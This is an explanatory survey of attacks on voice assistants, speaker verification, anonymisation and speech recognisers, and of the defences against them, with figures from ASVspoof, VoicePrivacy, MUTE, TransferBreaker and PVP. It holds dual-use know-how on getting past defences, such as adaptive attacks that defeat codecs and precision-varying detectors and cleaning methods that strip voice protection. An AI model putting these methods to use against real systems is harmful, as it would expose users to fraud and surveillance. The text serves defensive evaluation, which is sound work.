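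Manufacturers can defend against light-based attacks by shielding the microphone with an opaque barrier that sound can travel around. A fabric cover may not be enough, since the Google Home Mini had one and was still vulnerable. A device with several microphones can also compare their signals, because a voice reaches all of them and a narrow laser beam reaches only one. None of the tested devices appeared to do this, and it would not stop every attack. Sugawara and colleagues also controlled a Google Home from about ten metres with a beam wide enough to cover all its microphones.

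Other defences try to tell whether a sound came from a person or a loudspeaker. Some require extra sensors, which raise the price of the device. *SoK* describes one detector that works only within 6 cm and another that works at 5 metres, which is nearly enough for an average room. The second detector also withstood attackers who knew how it worked.

An extra check before sensitive actions can help even if the microphone remains vulnerable. Sugawara and colleagues suggest that the device ask a simple random question, which an attacker behind a closed window may not hear. A PIN offers some protection, but only if the device limits the number of attempts. Alexa allowed three wrong attempts. One smart lock connected to Google Assistant allowed any number, and the researchers eventually opened it by trying every code.

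Before publishing their results in November 2019, the researchers informed Google, Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Tesla, Ford, the lock maker August and Analog Devices, a major supplier of microphones. Their paper does not report what any of these companies changed. The ranges in the table are for devices that were on the market by 2019. Newer models may have different microphones, barriers or checks, so their vulnerability has to be measured separately. A software update that improves speech recognition does not necessarily make the microphone safer.

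## Tests of cloned, disguised and anonymised voices

Sugawara and colleagues used a laser to attack phones that checked whether the wake word came from the phone's owner. A cloned voice that passes such a check defeats the check's purpose. Voice checks also threaten the privacy of people who want a machine to recognise their words without identifying them.

### How a voice check works

When someone registers their voice, a neural network turns a few sentences of their speech into a single vector that describes the voice. Developers train the network so that vectors from the same person point in nearly the same direction, whatever the person says. On a later call, the program computes a new vector b and compares it with the stored vector a:

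similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ · ‖b‖)

The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way and close to 0 if they have little in common. The program accepts the caller if the similarity is above a threshold.

Suppose a bank tests its system with 100 calls from customers and 100 calls from strangers who claim to be those customers:

| Threshold | Customers rejected | Strangers accepted |
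|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 18 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 1 |

A higher threshold keeps out more strangers but also turns away more customers. The equal error rate (EER), 5% here, is the error rate at the threshold where both errors are equally common. It is convenient for comparing systems, but an organisation may prefer another threshold. A bank that loses a lot of money on each false acceptance might choose 0.5 and offer the 15 rejected customers another way to log in.

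In *ASVspoof 5*, Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024) measured an equal error rate of about 5% for a standard verification system when impostors used their own voices, and a much higher rate when they used cloned voices. Cloning software is designed to reproduce the features that verification relies on, so a stricter threshold is of limited use. Many systems therefore need a separate detector that looks for signs of artificial speech, whoever the voice resembles.

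### The ASVspoof 5 competition

ASVspoof, a series of competitions for detectors of faked speech, began in 2015. For the fifth edition, the organisers took genuine speech from English audiobooks that almost 2,000 volunteers had recorded with their own equipment. Earlier editions had used about 100 speakers in a studio. Research groups then cloned the voices, either by synthesising speech from text or by converting one person's speech into another's voice. They could test their clones on sample detectors and improve the clones before the competition. The organisers also altered some clones with a filter computed to mislead the detector, the speaker verification system or both.

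The main test contained 138,688 genuine and 542,086 fake recordings, some of them compressed as they would be on a phone line or the internet. Teams could train only on the supplied data in the closed condition, but could also use models pretrained on large outside collections in the open condition. The best EER was 8.61% in the closed condition and 2.59% in the open one. The organisers' two detectors, whose designs had worked well in earlier editions, had EERs of 29% and 36%.

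Even an error rate of 2.59% would cause many false alarms. If 500 of 10,000 calls were fake, a detector with this rate would miss 13 fakes and reject 246 genuine callers, so about a third of its alarms would be false.

None of the 16 attacks in the test appeared in the training data, but several were variants of attacks in the development data, which teams could use to check their systems. One version of the cloning program YourTTS was in the development data, but a different version was still the hardest attack to detect in the open condition. In the closed condition, the hardest was MaryTTS, an older program that joins fragments of recorded speech, so a detector that catches recent clones can still miss an old method.

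The organisers ranked the systems by a cost that reflects how rare fakes are and how much harm they do. They assumed that 5% of recordings are fake and that accepting a fake is ten times as costly as rejecting a genuine speaker. The relative weight of wrongly rejecting genuine speech is then (1 × 0.95) / (10 × 0.05) = 1.90, and the cost is

1.90 · (share of genuine speech rejected) + (share of fakes accepted)

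The winning open system had a cost of only 0.075 at the best possible threshold, but finding that threshold requires knowing which test recordings are fake. At the threshold the organisers had fixed in advance, the cost rose to 1. That threshold was about −0.64 and the system's scores ran from 0 to 1, so it accepted every recording. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026) later showed, in a second paper called *ASVspoof 5*, that a simple conversion of the scores largely solved the problem. Even so, a low EER doesn't guarantee that a detector will make sensible decisions once installed.

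Another part of the competition tested detection and speaker verification together. The organisers' ready-made combination did hardly better than verification with a detector that guessed at random, scoring 0.68 against 0.69 on a similar scale that also counts real impostors (lower is better). The best open system scored 0.08.

### Detectors outside the competition

After the competition, four of the five best open teams agreed to run their systems on other collections. The table gives the lowest and highest EER among the four:

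| Collection | Lowest EER | Highest EER |
|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 (sample) | 3.3% | 4.3% |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.4% | 12.3% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | 16.3% | 26.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, attacks on voice login | 13.1% | 25.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, deepfakes | 10.6% | 14.9% |
| In the Wild (celebrities and politicians online) | 6.9% | 14.7% |

The fakes from 2015 came from much older synthesis methods, yet the detectors made more errors on them than on the recent ones. The 2026 paper concludes that detectors learn the peculiarities of particular collections. The synthesis methods and the recordings changed at the same time, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The same systems had detected new attacks on audiobook speech fairly well, so the change of recordings probably explains much of the drop in performance.

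Adding training data had limited benefit. The organisers trained one detector on each of seven combinations of data from three ASVspoof editions and tested it on 14 collections. With the best combination, the detector still had an equal error rate (EER) of 12.65% over all the test recordings together. No combination brought the EER below 21% on the Codecfake collection.

Newer detectors have improved on some of the competition results. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) reports an EER of 3.60% on ASVspoof 5 and 0.03% on another collection, SpoofCeleb. The detector's error rate on ASVspoof 5 ranged from 0.48% to 7.74% depending on the attack, and YourTTS was again the hardest to detect. In *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), the company Neural Defend claims a far lower EER of 0.14% for its own detector. The competitors had to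 follow rules about their training data, so the paper presents the comparison with them only as context. Given the drop in performance of the competition's best systems, a buyer would also want results on recordings from the setting where the detector will be used.

### One sound against both checks

*A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) covers voice cloning and other attacks on voice logins, including poisoned training data, perturbations that mislead speaker verification, and attacks on spoofing detectors. Many voice-controlled products depend on a speech recogniser and a speaker check, so an attacker may have to deal with both.

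*DUAP* uses a single universal perturbation, a sound meant to work when added to any recording, to try to cause a wrong transcript and make the voice pass as a chosen speaker's. The search minimises the sum of two losses, one for each goal. The gradients of these losses were almost at right angles, so a small change that helps with one goal usually has little effect on the other. The researchers computed the sound using Whisper small and three speaker models, then also tested it on systems they had not used in the search.

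The sound caused a character error rate of at least 50% in every transcript from Whisper and DeepSpeech2, in 84% of those from the commercial services of Tencent and Alibaba, and in 60% of those from iFLYTEK. All six speaker models, including three that were not used in the search, attributed at least 99.9% of the recordings to the chosen person.

The threat to a real product is much smaller than it appears from these numbers. The SNR was about −7 dB, so the added sound had five times the energy of the speech, and software that predicts listeners' ratings gave the altered audio 1.6 out of 5. The search used hearing thresholds to try to hide the added sound, but leaving them out changed the SNR by less than 0.1 dB. The speaker models also had to choose one of 81 registered people and, unlike a login system, could not reject an unknown voice.

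The attack also only garbles the transcript, so someone who passes as the owner still cannot use the garbled command to unlock a door. The researchers tested transcription and speaker identity on different collections of recordings, so they did not directly measure how often both attacks succeed on the same recording.

Attacks that target only the transcript can accidentally change the apparent speaker. Dar, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Phonetics on Speaker Identity in Adversarial Voice Attack*, used Carlini and Wagner's method to make DeepSpeech transcribe recordings of 109 people as 16 chosen texts. They checked whether two speaker models, ECAPA and ResNet, still matched each altered recording to the original speaker. They set the threshold for a match so that only one in 1,000 comparisons between different people would pass.

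| Text the attack produced | Speakers | Still matched: ECAPA | Still matched: ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" | 109 | 100% | 100% |
| "open the door" | 109 | 100% | 100% |
| "call emergency services" | 109 | 97% | 98% |
| "the quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog" | 109 | 91% | 98% |
| a 19-word sentence about a wizard and a frog | 81 | 44% | 72% |

Dar and colleagues call this effect identity drift and attribute it partly to the sounds in the target text, because texts with many sounds like "s", "sh" and "ch" did worse. But long texts also did worse, and match rates were lowest where the perturbation was loudest, at an SNR of about 15 dB. The effects of length, loudness and choice of sounds are therefore hard to separate, and Dar and colleagues did not compare the perturbation with ordinary noise of the same strength.

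The short texts matter most for security. If an attacker alters the owner's speech so that it becomes "open the door", a speaker check will probably still accept it. Drift in the long texts would lock the owner out but not let a particular impostor in. Moving a voice away from its owner is much easier than moving it towards someone else, which fits a result in *DUAP*: an earlier attack on transcription alone never made any of the speaker models choose the intended person.

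### Hiding the speaker

Voice anonymisation changes a recording to hide who is speaking while keeping the words clear. In a common approach, software separates a description of the speech sounds from the vector that describes the voice, replaces the vector, and synthesises the sentence again. A hospital could share recordings for research without revealing the patients' voices, though a patient who says their own name would still be identifiable.

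The VoicePrivacy Challenge, a series of competitions that began in 2020, evaluates voice anonymisation in two main ways, according to *Inference Attacks for X-Vector Speaker Anonymization* (2025). Word error rate (WER) measures how well a recogniser can still transcribe the words. The equal error rate (EER) of a speaker verification system measures how well the speaker's identity is hidden. A higher EER means better anonymisation, and at 50% the system does no better than guessing.

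A system could preserve every word by leaving a recording unchanged, but this wouldn't hide the speaker. Replacing the recording with silence would hide the speaker perfectly but give a WER of 100%. The organisers of the 2024 edition therefore compared systems at four levels of privacy, with minimum EERs of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and ranked them at each level by WER and by how well they preserved emotion.

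*The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (2026) reports an EER of 4.6% for unprotected speech. Of the 28 submitted systems that reached an EER of 10%, 21 also reached 20%. The highest EER, close to 50%, came from a system that transcribes the speech and has a synthetic voice read out the transcript. Text contains no trace of the voice, so this is about as private as anonymisation can get. But the new recording repeats every transcription error, and it loses the speaker's tone and hesitations unless the system restores them another way.

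An average EER can also hide who gets the protection. *The VoicePrivacy 2024 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2024) gives separate results for women and men on the development recordings. These are the EERs for three of the organisers' six reference systems:

| Speakers | Original | B1 | B2 | B5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 10.5% | 10.9% | 12.9% | 35.8% |
| Men | 0.9% | 7.5% | 2.1% | 32.9% |

B1 did almost nothing for the women in this test, although it made the men noticeably harder to identify. B2 helped neither group much.

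### Privacy depends on the attacker

*The VoicePrivacy 2020 Challenge* (2021) describes anonymisation as a game between users and attackers whose knowledge of the method varies. An attacker who trains a verification system on ordinary speech may fail because anonymised speech sounds different from the training data. A better-prepared attacker runs other people's recordings through the same anonymiser and trains on the results. The 2024 competition used this stronger attacker.

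In *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge*, Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2025) invited teams to identify speakers in recordings from several of the 2024 systems. The best attackers lowered the EER by 25% to 44% relative to the organisers' attacker. A reduction of this size would bring an EER of 40% down to between 22% and 30%. A published EER is therefore an upper estimate of a speaker's privacy against a more skilled attacker. This matters especially for recordings that stay online, because people can attack them years later with better tools.

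The 2026 edition made its attacker stronger by pretraining it on a large amount of voice-converted speech. *LiveAnon* (2026), which presents an anonymiser for live speech, warns that this change means EERs from the two editions are not directly comparable. A lower EER in 2026 does not necessarily mean that a system protects people less well.

The challenge computes its WER and EER on LibriSpeech's audiobooks. In conversation, people also reveal who they are through their favourite phrases and the names and places they mention. Changing the voice hides none of this, and a test on audiobooks cannot measure it.

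### Perturbations that speakers use themselves

Anonymisation does not help people who want friends or viewers to recognise their voice. A protective perturbation leaves the voice recognisable to people but is meant to make the recording less useful to a machine. In 2022, Chiquier and colleagues proposed that speakers use perturbations against speech recognisers used for eavesdropping.

In a live conversation, the defender has to disturb words before anyone says them, as the attackers did in the experiments by Xie, Cullen and colleagues. Those attacks reached an average WER of 28% without any delay, which may be enough to corrupt meeting notes. That would do little to keep a conversation secret, since an eavesdropper who gets about three quarters of the words right can usually follow the subject.

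Recorded speech is easier to protect because there is time to compute a perturbation for the whole file. Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *MUTE*, mainly want to stop people from using a recording to animate a portrait, which makes the person in the picture appear to speak. Their perturbation disrupts the match between the sound and the lip movements. An optional addition protects against cloning by making the speaker vector of the altered recording x + δ as different as possible from that of the original x:

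minimise cos(E(x), E(x + δ))

Here E is a network that computes speaker vectors, and the program averages the result over two such networks. The researchers then gave protected recordings to three cloning programs and checked whether a separate verification system still matched the clones to the original speaker. The table shows the share of clones that no longer matched, for two weights given to the cloning protection:

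| Cloning program | Unprotected | Low weight | High weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice | 2.5% | 67.7% | 74.1% |
| XTTS-v2 | 2.8% | 99.3% | 99.7% |
| Chatterbox | 4.5% | 43.9% | 52.7% |

Kim and colleagues treat CosyVoice and XTTS-v2 as white-box tests and Chatterbox as a black-box test. The Chatterbox result is therefore the best guide to what happens when a stranger uses an unknown program, and about half of its clones still matched. The higher weight also weakened the protection against animated portraits. Only software judged the clones. A clone that fails a verification system might still convince a relative on the phone, which would matter to many victims of voice fraud.

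The protection also makes recordings worse for honest listeners. With the main version, which lacks the addition against cloning, Whisper's WER on the protected recordings was 10% to 12%. Their PESQ score for sound quality was between 2.5 and 2.9, compared with 4.5 for the originals.

### Removing the protection

Someone who publishes a protected recording cannot change it afterwards, while anyone who downloads it can try different ways to clean it. Kim and colleagues tested several of these. They used a score for how well the lips in the resulting video match the sound, where a low score means that the protection works:

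| Treatment of the recording | Lip-match score |
|---|---|
| No protection | 5.66 |
| Protected, not cleaned | 1.33 |
| Noise removal with Demucs | 1.53 |
| Filtering out some frequencies | 2.25 |
| Reduction to 8,000 samples a second and back | 2.91 |
| Cleaning with a generative model (WavePurifier) | 3.49 |
| Cleaning designed against this protection | 4.27 |

Demucs, which separates speech from other sounds, hardly helped, because the perturbation is in the same frequencies as the voice. Lowering the sampling rate and raising it again undid more than a third of the protection. A cleaner designed by someone who knew how MUTE works undid about two thirds. MUTE still resisted cleaning better than the six earlier methods in the comparison, whose scores after such cleaning were all between 4.78 and 4.93.

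These tests covered only lip movements. They do not establish whether the same cleaning would make a protected voice easy to clone again, because the protection against cloning changes other features of the sound.

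## Defences, the attacks that adapt to them, and mathematical guarantees

The voice protection in *MUTE* was weakest against a cleaner designed to remove it. Similarly, a recogniser's defence can stop every attack computed for the undefended recogniser and still fail once the attacker takes the defence into account. The most informative tests therefore use adaptive attacks, which look for a perturbation that works on the recogniser and its defence together.

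### How attackers adapt

Attackers with full access to a model find a perturbation by calculating slopes back from the transcript to the audio. Some defences disrupt this calculation. MP3 compression, for example, rounds numbers, and a tiny change to a number usually leaves its rounded value unchanged. The slope is then zero and gives the search no direction. Defences that add random noise make the slopes change from one run to the next. In both cases the attack may fail even though a harmful perturbation exists.

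Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, got around both problems with methods from earlier work by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner. When their program works backwards through a step without useful slopes, it treats the step as if it left the audio unchanged. It handles randomness by averaging the slopes over 16 runs.

They used these methods in targeted attacks on DeepSpeech2. The search makes the perturbation as quiet as it can while still producing the chosen sentence, so it nearly always succeeds, and the useful measure is how loud the perturbation has to be. MP3 compression did not stop the attack but made it easier to hear. The average SNR fell from 27 dB without a defence to 16 dB with compression, which means the perturbation had about 3.5 times the amplitude. Compression also raised the WER on normal speech from 8% to 9%.

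### Transforming the sound

MP3 compression belongs to a family of defences that alter every recording slightly before transcription, in the hope of destroying the perturbation and keeping the words. WaveGuard, from 2021, is a well-known example. Liao and colleagues, who developed the attack that rebuilds speech with a vocoder, tested it on Whisper small. They also tested AudioPure, which cleans the audio with a generative model, and a version of Whisper trained on attacked recordings. These are the word error rates on English audiobooks:

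| Attack | No defence | WaveGuard | AudioPure | Trained on attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.75% | 6.76% | 6.17% | 5.72% |
| Basic gradient search | 61.06% | 15.47% | 8.38% | 8.69% |
| Search with momentum | 77.65% | 32.25% | 27.33% | 16.20% |
| Search with momentum and steadier slopes | 78.84% | 55.36% | 42.38% | 30.29% |
| Muting sound | 99.52% | 7.62% | 6.80% | 6.11% |
| Rebuilt speech | 75.43% | 57.03% | 70.86% | 71.26% |

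(With momentum, each step of the search partly continues in the direction of earlier steps.)

WaveGuard looks excellent against the muting sound and poor against the steadier gradient search, although the muting sound did more damage to the undefended model. Liao and colleagues computed all of these attacks on the ordinary Whisper small, without taking the defences into account. An attacker who accounted for the defences could probably do more damage.

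A recent study of neural codecs shows how misleading a weak adaptive test can be. A neural codec is a network that compresses sound. Its encoder turns a short stretch of audio into a vector r₁, and the codec replaces this vector with the nearest entry q₁ in a learned list called a codebook. It then does the same with the remainder, using a second codebook, and so on:

rₖ₊₁ = rₖ − qₖ

The decoder rebuilds the sound from the sum of the chosen entries. The rebuilt speech is coarse and may lose words when there are few codebooks, but using many makes it accurate enough to preserve the perturbation too.

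Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, first used an attack that ignored the codec. It could change each sample by at most 0.1% of the recording's peak. The codecs and Opus, an older compression method, ran at nearly the same bit rate, and MP3 at a higher one:

| Treatment | Whisper base | Wav2Vec 2.0 base |
|---|---|---|
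| None | 38.5% | 10.1% |
| MP3 | 19.6% | 17.5% |
| Opus | 19.2% | 16.7% |
| EnCodec | 10.5% | 5.7% |
| DAC | 11.1% | 6.3% |
| Mimi | 8.9% | 5.2% |

On clean, untreated recordings, Whisper's WER was 5.3% and Wav2Vec 2.0's was 3.9%. The neural codecs therefore removed most of the damage. MP3 and Opus harmed Wav2Vec 2.0 more than the attack did.

The researchers then tried the standard adaptive attack, which computes slopes as if the codec left the audio unchanged. The codecs seemed to do even better against it. With EnCodec, Whisper's WER was only 7.1%, although this attack could make changes five times as large. An attacker who knows more and can change more should do at least as well, so the low WER was probably due more to a weak search than to a strong codec. Measurements of the loss confirmed that the search was making little progress.

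A better attack replaces the choice of the nearest entry with a weighted average of all entries e in the codebook:

weight of e = exp(−‖r − e‖² / τ) / (the same expression summed over all entries)

Nearby entries count most, but every weight changes smoothly with the sound, so the slopes are useful again. During the search, the program gradually lowers τ, which brings the average closer to the nearest entry. The researchers tested the finished perturbation on the real codec, where it caused far more errors than the standard adaptive attack, particularly with few or a moderate number of codebooks. The advantage of using a moderate number of codebooks largely disappeared. The researchers did not tune the attack for each codec, so an attacker who did might cause more errors.

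### Cleaning with a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to turn noise into realistic sound in many small steps. To clean a recording x, defenders first add noise z on purpose:

x′ = √a · x + √(1 − a) · z

Here a is between 0 and 1, and a smaller a means more noise. The model then removes the noise step by step. The noise is meant to drown out the perturbation, so that the model rebuilds only what resembles natural speech. With too little noise the perturbation survives, and with too much some of the words are also lost.

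AudioPure works this way. In tests by Liao and colleagues, it cut the WER under the basic gradient search from 61.06% to 8.38% and raised the WER on normal English speech by only 1.4 points. The result for normal Chinese speech is doubtful. The reported character error rate was 6.29% without cleaning and 27.67% with it. But for recordings that began with the muting sound, the rate after the same cleaning was only 5.96%, and an attack should not make speech easier to transcribe.

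*TransferBreaker* tested a different diffusion cleaner in front of Whisper medium, fine-tuned for Polish and Portuguese, and also found that cleaning made recognition of normal speech much worse. The WER on normal speech rose from 9.6% to 23.1% in Polish and from 12.5% to 29.4% in Portuguese. Under attack, the WER was still above 50% in both languages. CleanUNet, an ordinary noise remover, did little harm to recognition of normal speech but left the WER under attack above 60%.

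Neither comparison included an attack computed through the cleaner. Such an attack takes a lot of computation because each gradient has to pass back through many denoising steps. The vocoder attack got past AudioPure without doing this, probably because its output already resembles natural speech, so the cleaner has little to remove.

### Adversarial training

Training on recordings with café noise helps with café noise. Adversarial training applies the same idea to attacks, but it has to compute a new perturbation for the recogniser as it is at each stage of training. If θ stands for the recogniser's learned numbers, the aim is to

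minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

The inner part searches for the most harmful perturbation within the limit ε, and the outer part adjusts the model so that its output stays close to the correct transcript y even under that perturbation. In practice, training only approximates the inner maximum with a few steps, because it has to repeat the search for every recording.

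Even so, adversarial training is much slower than ordinary fine-tuning. In the *TransferBreaker* experiments with Whisper medium, one pass through 30 hours of Polish speech took 2.91 hours, compared with 0.42 hours for ordinary fine-tuning. Adversarial training also left models less accurate on normal speech, with an average WER of 20.3% across three languages and four models, compared with 16.4% after ordinary fine-tuning.

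Adversarial training has no hidden step for an attacker to get around, so the natural adaptive attack is a white-box attack on the finished model. At an SNR of 27 dB, quieter than the 22 dB perturbations used in training, this attack produced a WER of 54% to 62% on Whisper medium and Wav2Vec 2.0. Models without adversarial training reached 84% to 110% even when the attacker had access only to the public model they were derived from. Adversarial training therefore helps, but a model that gets more than half the words wrong under attack is still useless to the person speaking.

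### TransferBreaker

Many organisations fine-tune a public model on their own recordings and keep the result private. *TransferBreaker* shows that this secrecy gives little protection. The study fine-tuned four public models for Polish, Portuguese and Arabic, then attacked the fine-tuned versions with untargeted perturbations computed using only the original models. The average WER of the fine-tuned versions rose from 16.4% to 92.6%. Fine-tuning on 1,000 hours of Polish parliamentary speech instead of 30 lowered the WER under attack by only four or five points, to about 82%.

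Under these attacks, Whisper often produced fluent text unrelated to the recording. For a Portuguese sentence about a train that arrived ten minutes late, it output a subtitle credit and a message thanking the audience for watching. The CTC models mostly produced misspelt fragments of words, which are easy to recognise as errors.

The defence uses a narrower form of adversarial training. Since the attacker works on the public model, the program also computes the training perturbations there, instead of looking for everything that could harm the private model. The full objective has three terms:

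L(f(x), y) + 4 · L(f(x + δ), y) + 2.5 · (1/d) · ‖h(x + δ) − h₀(x)‖²

The first two terms reward correct transcripts of the normal and attacked recordings. The third penalises the private model when its encoder output for the attacked recording, h(x + δ), is far from the public model's output for the normal recording, h₀(x). Here d is the number of values compared.

Half the perturbations, on average, come from the public model alone. For the rest, the search starts with the public model's slopes and gradually mixes in those of the private model to find sounds that harm both. This mixture matters when attackers copy the defence. With perturbations from the public model alone, and without the third term, a Polish version of Whisper medium had a WER of 22.4% when the attack also came from that public model. The WER was 57.6% when the attack came from a copy that the attacker had trained with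 the same defence. With the full method, the WERs were 24.2% and 44.1%, respectively.

On average, the full method reduced the WER under attacks from the public model to 27.8%, compared with 42.8% for ordinary adversarial training. It was also slightly more accurate on normal speech, at 18.9%. But the advantage shrinks as the attacker learns more. The table gives the range of WERs for Whisper medium and Wav2Vec 2.0 in Polish and Portuguese:

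| What the attacker has | WER with TransferBreaker |
|---|---|
| The public model | 21.7–32.7% |
| The defence method and other speech in the same language | 40.7–48.9% |
| The defence method and the private training data | 45.2–53.4% |
| The private model itself | 54.5–61.0% |

When the attacker trained a copy of the defence on other speech, TransferBreaker's average WER was 43.1% over three models and the same two languages. Ordinary adversarial training did almost as well, with 45.0%. When the attacker had full access to the private model, the two defences were within 0.6 points of each other. Most of TransferBreaker's advantage therefore depends on the attacker not copying the defence, although making a copy takes effort and suitable recordings.

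Training also slowed further, to 5.2 hours for each pass through the Polish recordings. Because of the cost, the researchers never repeated the training to see how much the results vary by chance. They tested only untargeted attacks supplied as audio files.

In babble noise at 15 dB, the Polish version of Wav2Vec 2.0 had a WER of 20.7% with TransferBreaker and 22.6% with ordinary fine-tuning, although the TransferBreaker version was worse on clean speech. Training against attacks can apparently help with ordinary noise too, though training on ordinary noise did not help Whisper small resist attacks.

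### Detecting an attack

A service can also try to detect attacked recordings and refuse to transcribe them. Temporal dependency, a method from 2019, transcribes the first part of a recording alone and compares the result with the beginning of the full transcript. For normal speech the two should nearly match. A targeted perturbation is tuned to the whole recording, so the first part alone often doesn't produce the beginning of the false sentence.

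DistriBlock, from 2024, looks at how certain the recogniser is. At each step, the recogniser assigns a probability p to every possible piece of text, and the program computes the entropy:

H = −Σ p · log p

Entropy is zero if one option has all the probability and large if many options are about equally likely. Attacked recordings tend to have an unusual average entropy. Noise flooding, an older method, adds random noise until the transcript changes and uses the amount of noise needed as a sign of attack.

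A common measure for such detectors is the AUROC, the chance that an attacked recording gets a more suspicious score than a normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, compared these three detectors with a new one of their own, on targeted attacks in English. Each range covers three versions of a recogniser:

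| Recogniser | Noise flooding | Temporal dependency | DistriBlock | PVP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTC | 0.87–0.89 | 0.93–0.94 | 0.99 | 0.91–0.95 |
| Recurrent attention model | 0.70–0.73 | 0.81–0.83 | 0.96–0.97 | 0.91–0.98 |
| Transformer | 0.89–0.91 | 0.85–0.91 | 0.97 | 0.75–0.78 |
| Whisper | 0.85–0.91 | 0.91–0.96 | 0.94–0.99 | 0.77–0.86 |

DistriBlock did best overall, but it needs the recogniser's internal probabilities, which a commercial service may not reveal. Temporal dependency could not handle recordings of one or two words, a serious gap for voice commands, so the comparison excluded those recordings. The attacks tested were not designed to avoid detection.

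### Precision-Varying Prediction

The new detector relies on the way computers store numbers. The FP32 format uses 32 bits and keeps about seven significant digits. FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits. FP16 keeps about three digits, while BF16 keeps two to three but covers a much wider range of values. Running the same recogniser in another format changes the rounding in thousands of intermediate results. This rarely matters for normal speech, because the correct words usually score well above the alternatives. An attack that keeps its perturbation quiet may give the false words only a slightly higher score, so a small change in rounding can make the attack fail.

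The simplest defence is to choose the format at random for each recording. Pizarro and colleagues tested this on 18 models of the four types in the table, including German versions of two types. The WER on clean English audiobooks usually changed by less than 0.1 points. The recurrent attention model was an exception, as the version trained in FP16 had a WER of 2.92% in its own format, 5.75% in BF16 and 3.84% with a random choice. The researchers describe the changes as minimal, which is true only of the other types.

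Choosing the format at random is a weak defence against attacks, because a third of the time it picks the one for which the attacker computed the perturbation. In English, the transcript matched the attacker's sentence exactly in 34% to 88% of cases, depending on the model and the attack. Attacks that failed to produce an exact match often partly succeeded. When the researchers attacked a CTC model in FP32 and ran it in BF16, 83% of the transcripts deviated from the attacker's sentence, but only about a quarter of the words were wrong. A command such as "delete every file" is still dangerous with one word misspelt. The experiments did not measure how often the speaker's real words were recovered.

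Liao and colleagues tried a variant in which the formats vote on the transcript. It barely affected the transcription of normal speech, with a WER of 4.80%, but gave little protection against untargeted attacks. The WER under the basic gradient search fell from 61.06% to 45.62%, and under the two stronger searches it fell by less than two percentage points.

Comparing the transcripts is a better use of the idea. If a recogniser f runs in K formats, the disagreement score is the average WER between all pairs of transcripts:

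D(x) = 2 / (K(K − 1)) · Σ WER(fᵢ(x), fⱼ(x)), summed over all pairs i < j

Suppose two formats give "delete every file" and the third gives "delete the file". One pair agrees and the other two pairs each differ in one word out of three, so the score is the average, (0 + 1/3 + 1/3) / 3, or about 22%. For one CTC model, normal speech scored 0.17% on average. The detector learns the usual range from 200 normal recordings and flags scores far outside it. It takes 0.08 seconds per recording, compared with 7.36 seconds for noise flooding.

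An attacker who knows about the formats can include all of them in the search:

minimise ‖δ‖ + c · average over formats p of L(fₚ(x + δ), t)

This attack worked every time. The recogniser transcribed the attacker's sentence exactly in all three formats, so there was no disagreement to detect. The perturbation only had to be about 1 to 2.4 dB louder than before.

Pizarro and colleagues then combined their method with DistriBlock in two ways. The first combination uses the average entropy and the disagreement score, and the second uses the average entropy in each of the three formats. They tested both on German CTC models. The last column gives the segmental SNR, which averages the SNR over short stretches of the recording, so it is not directly comparable with the figures for whole recordings:

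| Detector | AUROC, ordinary attack | AUROC, adaptive attack | SNR of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVP | 0.86–0.94 | 0.47–0.48 | 17.4 to 18.8 dB |
| DistriBlock | 0.95–0.96 | 0.68–0.70 | 14.5 to 15.3 dB |
| Entropy and disagreement | 0.98–0.99 | 0.63–0.64 | 8.4 to 10.1 dB |
| Entropy in three formats | 0.95–0.96 | 0.47–0.53 | −0.5 to 3.6 dB |

To get past the last detector, the attacker had to make the perturbation about as strong as the speech in the worst case. Anyone listening would hear it, although Pizarro and colleagues did not run a listening test. The detector itself then did no better than guessing, so the defence works only if a person listens to the recording, and nobody listens to most of the files that a transcription service handles.

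The required loudness may also be lower than these results suggest. The adaptive search ran for 1,000 steps, a quarter as many as the ordinary attacks, on a harder problem. Prescott and colleagues found that a better search can change the results for codecs substantially, so one might also find quieter perturbations here.

### Randomised smoothing

All these defences might fail against an attack that nobody has thought of yet. Randomised smoothing avoids this uncertainty, at least in principle, because it comes with a proof that covers every perturbation below a certain size. The method comes from image classification. Instead of classifying an input x once, the program adds random noise z many times and chooses the most common label:

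g(x) = the label k for which P(f(x + z) = k) is highest

The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every sample. If the perturbation δ is small compared with this noise, the noisy versions of x and x + δ are similar, so the vote should give the same result.

With ten possible labels, a majority vote over a few hundred runs usually produces a clear winner. Speech recognition has many more possible outputs. When Olivier and Raj added noise about 15 dB below the speech, 100 noisy copies of a recording typically gave 100 different transcripts, so no transcript won the vote. Averaging the network's scores before it chooses the words is also vulnerable, because an attack can produce extremely high scores in a few runs and dominate the average.

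They solved this with ROVER, a program that the American standards institute NIST introduced in 1997 to combine the output of different recognisers. It lines up the transcripts and votes on each word separately. Suppose three noisy runs give:

- do not delete a file
- do not repeat the file
- to not delete the file

All three are wrong, but the correct word has at least two votes in each position, so the result is "do not delete the file". With σ = 0.02 on a scale where samples run from −1 to 1, DeepSpeech2's WER was 63% for a single noisy run, 69% with a majority vote over 100 runs and 50% with ROVER over 16 runs.

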